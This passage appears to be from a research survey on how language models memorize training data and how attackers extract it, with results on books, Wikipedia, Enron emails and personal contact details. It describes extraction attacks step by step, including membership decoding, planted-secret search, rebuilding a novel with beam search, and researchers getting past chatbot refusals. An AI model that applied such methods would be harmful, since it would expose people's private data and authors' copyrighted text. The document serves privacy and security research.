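| *The Great Gatsby* | Llama 2 7B | 13,390 | 0.47% | 1.21% | 1.22% | 1.79% |
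| *The Great Gatsby* | Llama 2 13B | 13,390 | 0.79% | 2.46% | 2.44% | 4.00% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | Llama 2 70B | 13,390 | 7.24% | 20.91% | 20.30% | 32.29% |
| *Winnie the Pooh* | Llama 2 70B | 6,152 | 3.75% | 10.86% | 10.70% | 15.64% |
| *Orlando* | Llama 2 70B | 21,822 | 0.11% | 0.31% | 0.29% | just over 0.4% |

### Wikipedia articles and emails

For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, the greedy test misses passages both because it checks only one output and because it requires an exact match. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.61 percent of the passages exactly. Accepting greedy outputs within five edits raised the rate to 1.62 percent. Requiring an exact match but allowing for random sampling gave almost the same rate, 1.61 percent, as measured by teacher forcing. Beam search with a tolerance of five edits avoids both problems and gave 2.57 percent, more than four times the exact greedy rate.

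The gap between greedy decoding and beam search, measured in percentage points, grew with model size. On the emails, however, the ratio between them shrank, with beam search finding 2.1 times as many exact copies as greedy decoding for the 1-billion-weight Pythia model and 1.6 times as many for the 12-billion-weight one.

The email rates are much higher than the Wikipedia rates. Pythia 12B reached 7.80 percent on email with near-copies included, while OLMo 2 13B, a model of similar size, reached 1.88 percent on Wikipedia. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues point out that The Pile includes the Enron collection without removing its many duplicates. Repetition is a plausible explanation for the gap, but the two models also differ in design and in the rest of their training data, and no experiment separated these factors.

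The choice of emails matters too. The greedy rate of 3.84 percent falls between the two earlier figures for the same model.

For many emails, the exact copy had a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, and near-copies raised the total to well above 0.1. A user sampling from the model would therefore see an exact or near copy of one of these emails two to ten times as often as an exact copy alone. This group of emails appeared at all four model sizes.

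### Cutting a book into overlapping passages

The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train its early Llama models. The researchers removed forewords, indexes and similar material from each file. They then took a 100-token passage starting at every 20th character, which gave 13,390 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

The 2025 study of books by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues introduced this method, with passages starting every 10 characters. Outsiders usually do not know how a developer's software divided a book during training, so trying many starting points reduces the chance of missing memorized text by starting in the wrong place.

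Because the passages overlap, a book's extraction rate can be much lower than the share of its text that appears in extractable suffixes. A 50-token suffix has roughly 200 characters, so each character of the book belongs to about ten suffixes. If 10 percent of the passages are extractable, their suffixes cover about 10 percent of the book when the passages are all consecutive, but almost all of it when they are evenly spaced, with one in every ten passages extractable.

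The rate is therefore roughly a minimum for the share of the text that extractable suffixes cover. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, that share is at least about a third and possibly much more. The 2025 study calls this share coverage and calculates it directly, as the percentage of a book's characters that lie in at least one extractable suffix.

Each test supplies the true prefix, and each passage needs its own queries, so neither number is the share of the book that someone could recover from the model alone.

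The number of extractable *Gatsby* passages rose from 240 for the 7-billion-weight model to 535 for the 13-billion-weight model and 4,324 for the 70-billion-weight model. The largest model had ten times as many weights as the smallest and 18 times as many extractable passages, with most of the increase coming between the 13-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight models.

The same 70-billion-weight model memorized very little of *Orlando*, although that book was also in its training data. Two of the extractable passages that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues print from *Orlando* are Virginia Woolf's quotations from other works, an essay by Joseph Addison and *Gulliver's Travels*. The model could have learned these passages from many other sources, so even the low rate for *Orlando* may overstate how much of Woolf's own prose it memorized.

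Even a model with 8 billion weights can memorize a lot of a famous book. Of 34,271 passages tested from *Pride and Prejudice*, 5,643 could be extracted exactly from Llama 3.1 8B. Allowing a single edit raised the count to 7,132, and allowing five raised it to at least 13,565.

### Passages that only near-copies reveal

Some passages reach the threshold only when near-copies are counted. *The Great Gatsby* has 76 such passages with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, 208 with the 13-billion-weight model and 1,606 with the 70-billion-weight model.

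Most of the 1,606 passages are well above the threshold. Their mean near-copy probability is 0.086, and the model would produce a near-copy of a passage at that level about once in 12 queries. For 1,289 of them, the search found no exact copy, so it recorded the probability of an exact copy as zero.

The passage with the highest total probability, 0.863, contains a typing error. The Books3 file reads "that afternoon whe Daisy tumbled short of his dreams", and Llama 2 70B writes "when" instead of "whe". This corrected version alone has a probability of 0.628, and other near-copies make up the rest. The exact measure gives the passage a probability of zero, although the model returns it almost word for word in about six of every seven queries.

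The model may have learned the correct spelling from other copies of the novel, or its general training on English may have made the non-word "whe" unlikely. Either way, a reader would consider the output a copy of Fitzgerald's sentence.

Other examples involve equally small differences. The *Winnie the Pooh* file has "honey-comb" in a passage where the model gives a higher probability to "honeycomb". The search found no exact copy of this passage, but the near-copies had a total probability of 0.643. For a passage quoted in *Orlando*, the probability of an exact copy is 0.0007, but the total is 0.408 when copies with different punctuation are included.

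Some of the zeros may have been recorded only because the search dropped the exact copy. Teacher forcing found 86 *Gatsby* passages whose exact copy was extractable from the 70-billion-weight model but missing from the search results. So up to 86 of the 1,606 passages may not belong in this group, too few to change the overall result.

Near-copies from a small model can also be an early sign of exact copying by a larger one. Of the 76 passages that were extractable only as near-copies from the 7-billion-weight model, 31 (41 percent) were extractable exactly from the 13-billion-weight model, compared with about 2.4 percent of all passages in the book. Of the 208 passages that were extractable only as near-copies from the 13-billion-weight model, 106 (51 percent) were extractable exactly from the 70-billion-weight model, compared with about 21 percent of all passages.

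The limit of five edits still misses some obvious copies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues rescored the unpruned search results for *Winnie the Pooh* and Llama 2 70B with BLEU, using the 0.75 cut-off from Ippolito and colleagues. Under BLEU, 1,012 passages were extractable, compared with 895 under the five-edit rule, and 889 passages met both criteria.

The 123 passages that only BLEU accepted differed from the original mainly in line breaks, punctuation and similar details, which can total 6 to 15 edits. The six that only the five-edit rule accepted contained unusual words, such as invented sounds, where small changes break up the runs of words that BLEU counts. On inspection, all of them were very close to the original.

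### Exact copies that the search missed

On Wikipedia, the unpruned search recovered 80 to 88 percent of the extractable exact copies that teacher forcing found. On the Enron emails, it recovered 80 percent for the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, 91 percent for the 2.8-billion-weight model and 94 percent for the two larger ones. It missed between 32 and 44 emails for each model, a smaller share of the total for the larger models because they had memorized more.

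Beam search recovered more exact copies with pruning than without it. On *Winnie the Pooh* with Llama 2 70B, the pruned search found 658 of the 668 extractable copies, compared with 624 without pruning. On *The Great Gatsby*, the pruned search recovered 97 percent with the 70B model. With the 7B model, it found slightly more than teacher forcing did because of rounding differences. The pruned search's lowest rate was 93 percent, on *Orlando*, where it missed only five passages.

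Pruning also found more near-copies. For *Winnie the Pooh* and Llama 2 70B, it raised the number of extractable passages from 895 to 962, while doubling the beam width added only another 26. The Wikipedia and email rates come from the unpruned search, so they probably underestimate the true rates by more than the book rates do, which matters when comparing kinds of text.

### How much of the risk comes from the exact copy

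For each extractable passage, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues divided the probability of the exact copy by the near-copy total. A result of 100 percent means that the search found only the exact text, and zero means that it found only altered versions. For the LLaMA 1 13B *Gatsby* passage, the result is 20 percent.

The median share changed with model size in a different way for each kind of text:

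| Text | Smallest model tested | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 4.69% (Pythia 1B) | rises to 38.82%, 49.77% and 61.94% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 27.53% (Llama 2 7B) | falls substantially |
| Wikipedia | 0.03% (OLMo 2 7B) | rises slightly but stays very low |

On the emails, small models tended to reproduce the text loosely, while large models more often reproduced it exactly. An exact-match test would therefore miss a larger share of the risk for small models, though on *The Great Gatsby* it would miss more for large models.

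For *The Great Gatsby*, the exact copy's median share of the total fell mainly because the largest Llama 2 model added thousands of new passages for which that share was typically small. The median share was 12.9 percent for passages that first became extractable at 70 billion weights. Among passages that were extractable from all three Llama 2 models, the median near-copy probability rose from 0.037 with 7 billion weights to 0.693 with 70 billion, so the fall does not mean that the larger model memorized the same passages less well.

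Cooper, Lemley and colleagues suggest that the *Gatsby* variants may come from training on several editions of the novel, or from what the model has learned about normal variation in spelling and punctuation. For the emails and Wikipedia, they say only that the rising shares are consistent with larger models memorizing the exact text more reliably. They did not test any of these explanations. One test would be to train some models on a single edition of a book and others on several, then compare the results.

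Part of the pattern may also come from the search. The published shares use the probability the search recorded for the exact copy, which is zero if the search dropped that copy. The unpruned search missed a larger proportion of exact copies for small models than for large ones. On the emails, this alone would make the share appear to rise with model size. It probably can't explain the whole increase, because the search found a similar proportion of exact copies for the three larger Pythia models, and the median share still rose from 38.82 to 61.94 percent.

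The Wikipedia median is less certain. For OLMo 2 7B, the search found exact copies of 55 passages, about 46 percent of the roughly 120 extractable ones. Teacher forcing found another 14 passages whose exact copies the search had missed. If most of these are among the passages with a recorded share of zero, the true median is probably well above 0.03 percent. Recalculating the shares with the teacher-forced probabilities would show whether it is, and would take almost no extra computation.

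### Other models and settings

All of these measurements come from completion models, the newest of which, OLMo 2 32B, dates from early 2025. The results may not carry over to chatbots or to more recent models, whose developers may have filtered or repeated their training text differently. The measurements also cover only 50-token suffixes and one decoding scheme.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues later applied the same search to whole books with Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from 2024. Counting near-copies raised coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* within 100,000 queries from 12.3 to 18.7 percent.

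At much lower probabilities, the order reversed. With a budget of 3 × 10²¹ queries, far beyond anything practical, exact copies covered 68.5 percent of the book and near-copies only 51.5 percent. The true near-copy figure must be at least 68.5 percent, because every exact copy also counts as a near-copy. Teacher forcing can score even an extremely improbable exact copy, but the search usually drops such texts before it can count them. The lower bound is therefore useful for text that a model might realistically produce, but it is a poor estimate of how much the model has memorized when very improbable text is included.

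In the same study, the researchers also treated the search as a way of generating text. For each prefix, they took only the most probable of the 800 texts that the unpruned search returned. These outputs included near-copies of suffixes covering 13.6 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. Using all 800 texts raised the coverage to 17.1 percent, but a person without the book could not tell which of the 800 matched it.

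For suffixes covering 2.3 percent of the book, beam search used about as much computation as 20 random samples and returned a near-copy that 100,000 random queries would probably not have produced. A low extraction probability means the risk from ordinary sampling is low, but it gives less protection against someone who has the weights and can choose a different way to generate text.

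## Extraction by attackers who do not have the text

Every estimate so far assumes that the tester already has the passage. An attacker who does not have the text must find a prompt that leads the model into memorized text, generate candidates, and then decide which ones came from the training data.

The thresholds from held-out controls help little with that decision. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues set theirs using human-written passages the model had never seen, and models give most such passages a very low probability. An attacker's candidates come from the model itself, so they tend to be probable even when they are invented. A fair set of controls would be generated text that matches nothing in the training data, which is hard to assemble without that data.

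Some attackers already have part of the text, such as a redacted contract or the free sample of a novel, so they have a true prefix and lack only the suffix.

### What each level of access permits

An attacker who has the weights can calculate the probability of any continuation, run any search, and examine the model's internal activations for signs that it was trained on a text. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of two open models, Qwen2-7B and Tulu3. The probes could partly separate training text from other text. A probe counted as informative only if it beat a baseline that did not use the model and if a probe trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. Training such a probe requires labeled examples of both kinds of text, which many attackers lack.

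If an interface returns probabilities for the top few next tokens, an attacker can compare them and continue the text from one ranked second or third.

Neither approach works if the model returns only text. A search has to rank partial texts by probability, and the attacker can't tell from the text alone how probable it was or what the alternatives were. The attacker can only send the same prompt many times and count the outputs, which takes thousands of queries when a text is rare. An attacker who does not know the target can still count how often an output recurs, but it may recur because it is predictable, not because the model memorized it. At a temperature of 0, repeated queries return much the same text, so the attacker learns almost nothing from the counts about the probabilities under ordinary sampling.

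### Searching for a planted secret

*The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes an early search method. The researchers inserted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" into a small collection of text and trained a model to predict that text one character at a time. They then scored the same sentence with every possible nine-digit number. The planted number was the most probable of the billion candidates, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it in one digit.

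Greedy decoding would have missed it. The model's most probable first digit was 0, while the planted number starts with 2.

The researchers measured memorization by "exposure", which depends on the secret's rank among all the candidates:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

With a billion candidates, a secret ranked first has an exposure of about 30 and one ranked 1,000th has an exposure of about 20. An attacker who guesses in order of probability needs half as many guesses for each extra point of exposure.

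Scoring every candidate is feasible for nine-digit numbers, but the researchers estimated that it would take 4,100 years on one graphics processor for 16-digit credit card numbers. They therefore searched for the shortest path through a tree. The root is the known wording, and each branch adds one character. The length of a branch is the negative logarithm of that character's probability. Adding the lengths along a path is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path leads to the most probable complete text.

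The search is based on Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes. It keeps all partial texts in a queue, repeatedly takes out the most probable one and adds its extensions. It stops when the text it takes out is complete. No other complete text can be more probable, because every text left in the queue is at most as probable and extending a text can't raise its probability.

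In the earlier example, the two opening tokens have probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The search first extends the more probable token, which gives ten texts with probability 0.055 each. The other opening token is now the most probable text in the queue, so the search extends it next and finds the complete text with probability 0.45.

This search is certain to find the most probable text because it keeps every partial text, whereas beam search discards most of them. It can take far longer than beam search, since it may have to extend nearly every partial text if all candidates are about equally probable. It works well on memorized secrets because they are clearly more probable than the other candidates. For a nine-digit number that occurred once in the training text, the search needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. To save time, the researchers extended many partial texts at once.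 The search is then no longer certain to find the most probable text, so after it found its first complete text, they ran it for as many rounds again.

Extraction succeeded when the exposure suggested that it should. For secrets with about a billion possible values, the search always worked when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (The estimates can exceed the true maximum of 30 because they come from a curve fitted to a sample of candidates.)

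The researchers also tested the search on real secrets by training a separate small model on the emails of each Enron employee who had sent a social security or credit card number. Within hours, the search recovered three of the ten numbers they list. They then planted phrases in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in email, which was trained on billions of word sequences. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. The model gave it about 1,000 times the probability of a random phrase, but this was still far too little for the search to find it.

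The method requires the attacker to know the form of the secret. In this case, the attacker has to know that nine digits follow "The random number is", which reduces the possible texts to a billion. Few attackers know enough about a page of prose to narrow the possibilities this much.

### Generating first and ranking afterwards

An attacker without a format to search can let the model write freely and look through the results. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports this attack on the largest version of GPT-2, which has about 1.6 billion weights. The researchers generated 200,000 texts and inspected those with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a low value means the model predicts the text well.

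The first attempt produced the full text of the MIT software license, the user guidelines of a video streaming site, and the email addresses and Twitter handles of some well-known people. Everything it found had probably appeared many times in the training data. Several hundred of the 200,000 texts were copies of the same user guidelines.

Sorting by perplexity also produced many false positives, because GPT-2 gave high probabilities to repetitive text, such as a repeated phrase, that it had not memorized. One remedy is to compare two scores for the same text. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports that the attack on GPT-2 later used ratios of perplexities, and also started some of the texts with snippets from the internet. In a comparison between models, a memorized address stands out if the second model has not memorized it too, while a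 repeated phrase does not, because any model can predict it easily.

Tests of this kind are called membership inference, because they are used to infer whether a text belongs to the training data. Nasr and colleagues checked how well one of them picks out real training text from a model's output. At the lowest cutoff on the test's score, a manual web search confirmed just over 30 percent of the outputs that passed, and 15 percent matched their own large collection of web text word for word. They call this high precision, and it is high for an attacker who can check the results, for instance by dialing a phone number. An attacker who can't check them would be wrong to trust any single output, since well over half remained unconfirmed.

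### Using a second model to choose each token

Ranking finished texts can't recover a passage that the model never generated, and under greedy decoding one wrong token can be enough to miss the passage. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (2026), Chen and Shokri proposed applying the membership test at every token instead, a method they call membership decoding.

The attacker needs a true prefix, an interface that returns the probabilities of the 20 most probable next tokens, and a second, weaker model that splits text into the same tokens. Generation then works as follows:

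1. The attacker sends the text so far to the target model and receives its top 20 tokens with their probabilities.
2. The attacker looks up the probability of each of those tokens in the weaker model.
3. The attacker calculates a score for each token, adds the token with the highest score to the text and repeats the process.

With the standard setting, the score is:

score = P(target model) / (0.75 × P(weaker model) + 0.25)

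The numerator is the token's probability in the target model. The denominator estimates the token's average probability across models that were trained on the passage and models that were not. For models that were not, Chen and Shokri use the weaker model's probability, P. For models that were, they assume a probability halfway between P and 1, which is 0.5P + 0.5. The average of the two is 0.75P + 0.25.

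An invented example shows why the added 0.25 matters:

| Next token | Target model | Weaker model | Plain ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common word | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| memorized word | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 1.39 |
| very rare word | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.04 |

The score picks the memorized word, whereas greedy decoding picks the common one. Dividing one probability by the other favors very rare words, because a tiny denominator makes the ratio huge. This plain ratio recovered no passages in the tests on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

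Chen and Shokri tested 1,000 training passages from each of seven parts of The Pile, including Wikipedia, GitHub code and scientific papers. The target was the last 10 tokens of each passage, and the prefix was the rest, at least 100 tokens. The weaker model was the 70-million-weight version of Pythia. They grouped the passages by how many of the 10 tokens were not the target model's top prediction given the correct earlier tokens. The table gives average results for the 6.9-billion-weight model.

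| Tokens that were not the first choice | Share of passages | Recovered by membership decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% | 87.1% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 0.2% |

By definition, greedy decoding recovers every passage in the first row and none in the others. Membership decoding recovers some passages that greedy decoding cannot. Among passages with one such token, it recovered 20.0 percent of those from general web pages and 12.0 percent of those from GitHub code, but less than 3 percent of those from scientific papers. But it misses about one in eight of the passages that greedy decoding recovers, because the score sometimes ranks a wrong token above a correct first choice. If the average rates are applied to the shares in the table, membership decoding would recover about 9.9 percent of all passages, slightly below the 10.5 percent from greedy decoding. An attacker would gain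 by running both methods, but would then often have two different candidates and no sure way to choose between them.

For passages with a single such token, longer suffixes were about as easy to recover as shorter ones. The 2.8-billion-weight model's recovery rate was 6.6 percent for 10-token suffixes and 6.0 percent for 50-token suffixes. Drawing 10 random samples or running a beam search of width 4 brought no clear improvement over membership decoding, and both take more computation.

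The attack is also limited to the candidate tokens that the interface returns. When the model's first choice was wrong, the correct token was among the top 20 about 80 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, no method that relies on the top-20 list could find it. Providers can make the attack harder by returning fewer candidates.

Chen and Shokri call the 89.5 percent of passages outside the first row "partially memorized", which is too strong. The label covers any training passage with at least one token that the model did not rank first, including passages where nearly every token was wrong. Ten-token endings are also often guessable. In the test of OLMo 2 32B with ten-token suffixes, unseen text accounted for about a quarter of the greedy copies. The main experiments here use only training passages, so they can't separate memorized tokens from predictable ones. They do show that an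 attacker with a true prefix and 20 probabilities per step can sometimes complete a passage that would be classified as safe under the greedy test.

### Rebuilding a novel from its first line

In their 2025 study of books, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tried to generate the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights are public. Their earlier tests had shown that the model could reproduce almost any part of the novel when given the text just before it. With 100 tokens of context instead of 50, the probability of an exact 50-token copy was often well above 90 percent.

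The initial prompt was the first line of the first chapter, which is 60 tokens long. Beam search with a width of 8 generated the next 50 tokens, and the software added these to the prompt and ran the search again. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the software dropped the oldest 50 at each step. Once the first line was gone, the prompt contained only text the model had generated.

The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. When it did, the software replaced the end marker with the heading of the next chapter, such as "CHAPTER TWO", and the model carried on. That was the only other help it received. The researchers needed nine attempts to find settings that worked, trying beam widths of 4 and 8, prompts of 1,500 and 3,000 tokens, and steps of 50 and 100 tokens.

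The result was nearly identical to the original. A word-by-word comparison gave a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Comparing whole sentences gave a lower score, 0.934, because a single formatting change makes a sentence count as different. Most differences were in spacing, capital letters and the marking of italics, and some were in spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum". The model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

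Random sampling would almost certainly not have produced an exact copy of the book. The novel has a little over 100,000 tokens, or about 2,000 steps of 50 tokens each. If each step had a 90 percent chance of being exact, the chance that all 2,000 were exact would be about 3 × 10⁻⁹². Beam search makes no random choices, so it avoids unlucky draws and returns the same book every time with the same settings. Its small errors had little effect on the text that followed, probably because the model was still conditioned on thousands of tokens of nearly correct text.

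This attack needs far less of the original text than any earlier measurement did. But the researchers chose a book they already knew the model had memorized, and they had a copy to judge the attempts against. They also had the model's weights, which made beam search possible.

### Whole books from commercial models

Users of most commercial chatbots have no such control. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025, through interfaces that returned only text.

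The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply roughly matched the next words of the original, they kept asking for more until the model refused or signaled the end of the book, or until they reached a limit on the number of requests. They supplied no further text from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 had safeguards that the researchers had to overcome.

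A single output could be longer than the book itself and contain copied text, invented scenes and repetition. To measure the copying, Ahmed and colleagues defined near-verbatim recall, which software calculates in four steps:

1. It finds runs of words that appear in both the book and the output, in the same order.
2. It joins runs that are at most two words apart and discards any resulting block with fewer than 20 matching words.
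3. It joins the remaining blocks if they are at most 10 words apart and discards those with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. It adds up the matching words in the blocks that are left and divides the total by the number of words in the book.

In one passage from *Frankenstein*, six short runs became a single block that spans 150 words of the book, but only the 141 words that match exactly count. The minimum of 100 words is stricter than the usual 50 tokens, which are about 37 words of English prose. The measure ignores passages that the model reproduces out of order, so it can miss real copying.

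The table gives recall for the main runs, calculated from the published word counts. A dash means that the study reports no full run.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | – |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
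| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | – |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | – |

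For the first *Harry Potter* book, the paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures: 95.8 percent for Claude, 76.8 for Gemini, 70.3 for Grok and 4.0 for GPT-4.1. Either way, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned four books almost whole, but most runs recovered less than a tenth of the book.

Even a low percentage can mean a lot of copied text. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but the 3.9 percent of the book it reproduced is about 3,200 words. The researchers recovered more when they restarted at each chapter by supplying its first sentence, so a model that refuses to continue may still have memorized more of the book.

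Extraction of a thirteenth book, the romance novel *The Duchess War*, failed at the first request with all four models. So did extraction of the control, a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. The control is limited because it was only one book and never reached the stage at which the researchers measured recall. Still, matching blocks of text this long are very unlikely to be due to chance. The longest from *Harry Potter* had more than 9,000 words.

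Computing the recall figures requires a copy of the book. An attacker without one would see only the output, and the share of it that is genuine varies widely. Matching blocks made up 97 percent of the words generated in Claude's *Harry Potter* run, but only 1.5 percent of the about 251,000 words in Grok's run on *A Game of Thrones*. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that the rest of the output often used the right character names and plot elements, so a reader who did not know the novel could easily mistake invented scenes for real ones.

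### Why recall is not a probability

Near-verbatim recall measures how much of a book appears in one output, so Claude's 92.3 percent does not mean that a user has a 92.3 percent chance of getting any given page. That chance would be an extraction probability, which measures how often a particular passage would appear across many outputs. The model may also readily reproduce a missing page from a different starting point, because each reply depends on everything generated before it.

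The runs were also atypical, because the researchers set the temperature to 0, adjusted other settings for each model and mainly reported the run that recovered the most text. They chose Gemini's settings by trying several on the first *Harry Potter* book, which may partly explain why Gemini's recall was 74.0 percent on that book and below 10 percent on every other. Because the settings differ, Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these results.

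Estimating the probability of extracting a passage would require repeating the run many times under ordinary sampling. If the passage appeared in half of the runs, an estimate within 10 percent would take about 100 runs. Claude's *Harry Potter* run cost about $120, so 100 runs would cost roughly $12,000. Gemini's run on the same book cost $2.44, so repeating it would be affordable, but the results would not provide an estimate for Claude.

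All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and providers can change their safeguards at any time. When the researchers checked again in December 2025, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), the fine-tuning study discussed earlier, retests Gemini 2.5 Pro and adds GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, using 81 copyrighted books. The prompts were plot summaries, which an attacker would need the book to write, so the experiment does not show what someone without the text could recover.

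Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives a further reason to distrust the study's main measure, which is based on five-word matches. After fine-tuning on synthetic stories instead of real novels, GPT-4o still scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest matching run was only 18 words. Cooper, who also co-wrote the study of the four commercial models, accepts the longest matches as real extraction. The longest match in a single output was about 460 words.

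## What the estimates show about personal data

An extraction probability describes one query with one prefix. Someone whose phone number is in the training data has a different concern, which is whether strangers will see it. That depends on which prompts can produce the number and how often people enter them:

expected appearances = sum over all prompts of (times people enter the prompt) × (probability that one query with it returns the record)

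Suppose a model returns a phone number with probability 0.001 after the opening line of a club's contact page, and people enter that line 10,000 times. The number appears ten times on average, and the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or 99.995 percent. Suppose a second phone number has the same probability, but its prefix is a sentence that only its owner knows. Nobody else will enter that sentence, so the prompt wouldn't expose the number to anyone else even if the probability were 0.9. An auditor who has both prefixes would give the two numbers the same score, because the model returns each with probability 0.001.

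It also matters how many people send the queries. One person whose script sends all 10,000 will almost certainly get the number, but if 10,000 people send one query each, about ten of them will see it. Hayes and colleagues suggest limiting queries to make extraction unlikely. With a limit of 100 per user, a user who reaches the limit has a 9.5 percent chance of seeing the number. But 100 such users send 10,000 queries between them, so the number still appears ten times on average.

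Prefixes known to people who lack the record, such as the text around a redacted phone number, fall between these two cases. The second owner is also safe only if no other prompt produces the number, and testing a single prefix can't show that.

### Real contact details in model outputs

A model can reveal personal data even when the prompt contains none. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested seven models trained on The Pile. They sent 5,000 prompts per run and compared the outputs with 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the Enron emails in that dataset. When the prompt was a blank email header, with nothing after "From:", "To:" and "Subject:", GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, produced 374 different real addresses per run, or about one new address for every 13 queries. Prompts taken from real training emails produced 413 addresses.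 They made a larger difference for phone numbers, producing 180 per run compared with 76 from the blank header.

Most of the email addresses and phone numbers the models generated were invented. Given the blank header, GPT-J generated 4,963 strings that looked like email addresses, and only 7.5 percent of them were in the Enron data. When Makhlouf and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo 1.3B with sentences such as "please send an email to", it generated 939 phone numbers per run, of which 15 were real. Counting everything that looks like a phone number would therefore overstate the leak by a factor of about 60.

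Repetition made a large difference. The table shows the share of real details that appeared at least once in the 315,000 outputs from all models and prompts.

| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

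These broad prompts rarely expose someone whose address occurs only once in the training data. Some of the hits may be lucky guesses. Phone numbers in one office often share their first six digits, which leaves only 10,000 possible endings. This might explain why rare phone numbers turned up more often than rare addresses. Makhlouf and colleagues accept that a model may have followed a pattern such as first.last@enron.com, but they still count these hits because a real person's details are exposed either way.

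In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) measured the risk when an attacker has the text just before an email address or phone number. Maricato drew 32 random continuations for each of 500 documents from The Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. A document counted as leaking if the exact address or number appeared after its own prefix but not after an unrelated one. The second condition excludes addresses and numbers that the model writes in any context.

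Pythia's 6.9-billion-weight model leaked 83 of the 500 details, or 16.6 percent. The rate was 21.3 percent for email addresses and 9.5 percent for phone numbers. It was 35.8 percent for details surrounded by code or markup and 12.1 percent for those surrounded by prose. The 410-million-weight model leaked 5.6 percent of the details overall.

With 32 samples, even a detail with a probability of 0.02 has only about a 50 percent chance of appearing, so the share of details above the usual threshold of 0.001 is probably higher than 16.6 percent. Because the weights are public, researchers could use teacher forcing to measure how much higher it is.

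### Memorized or guessed from the prompt

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most reported leaks of personal data are guesses. They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages, prompting them with the 100 tokens before each email address or phone number and using greedy decoding. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, returned 1.08 percent of the addresses and 0.23 percent of the phone numbers.

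They then measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt by dividing the length of the longest run of characters the two shared by the length of the answer. The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses the model got right and 0.50 for the others. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When they counted only cases with an overlap below 0.5, almost no correct answers remained. For many of the phone numbers the model got right, the prompt contained a fax number that differed by one or two digits.

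Maricato's control uses an unrelated prefix, which removes the name along with everything else, so it can't detect when a model builds an address from the name in front of it. Luo, Chen and colleagues found that the largest multilingual model could infer addresses from names and common patterns whether or not the person was in its training data. This weakens Maricato's argument that a model can't reproduce an unseen person's address by chance. Running Maricato's test on documents outside Pythia's training data would show how many of the 83 hits are guesses.

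The overlap rule errs in the other direction. It excludes many addresses that a model could have memorized, because most work addresses resemble their owner's name and the name usually comes first. It also can't explain the results with the blank header, which contains no names. The evidence supports real memorization of details that occur many times, at least in models trained on The Pile, but it is much weaker for details that occur once or twice.

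All these models are old or small, and the tests cover only email addresses and phone numbers, which software can recognize by their format. Names and postal addresses are harder to check.

### Why a 50-token match is a poor test for a phone number

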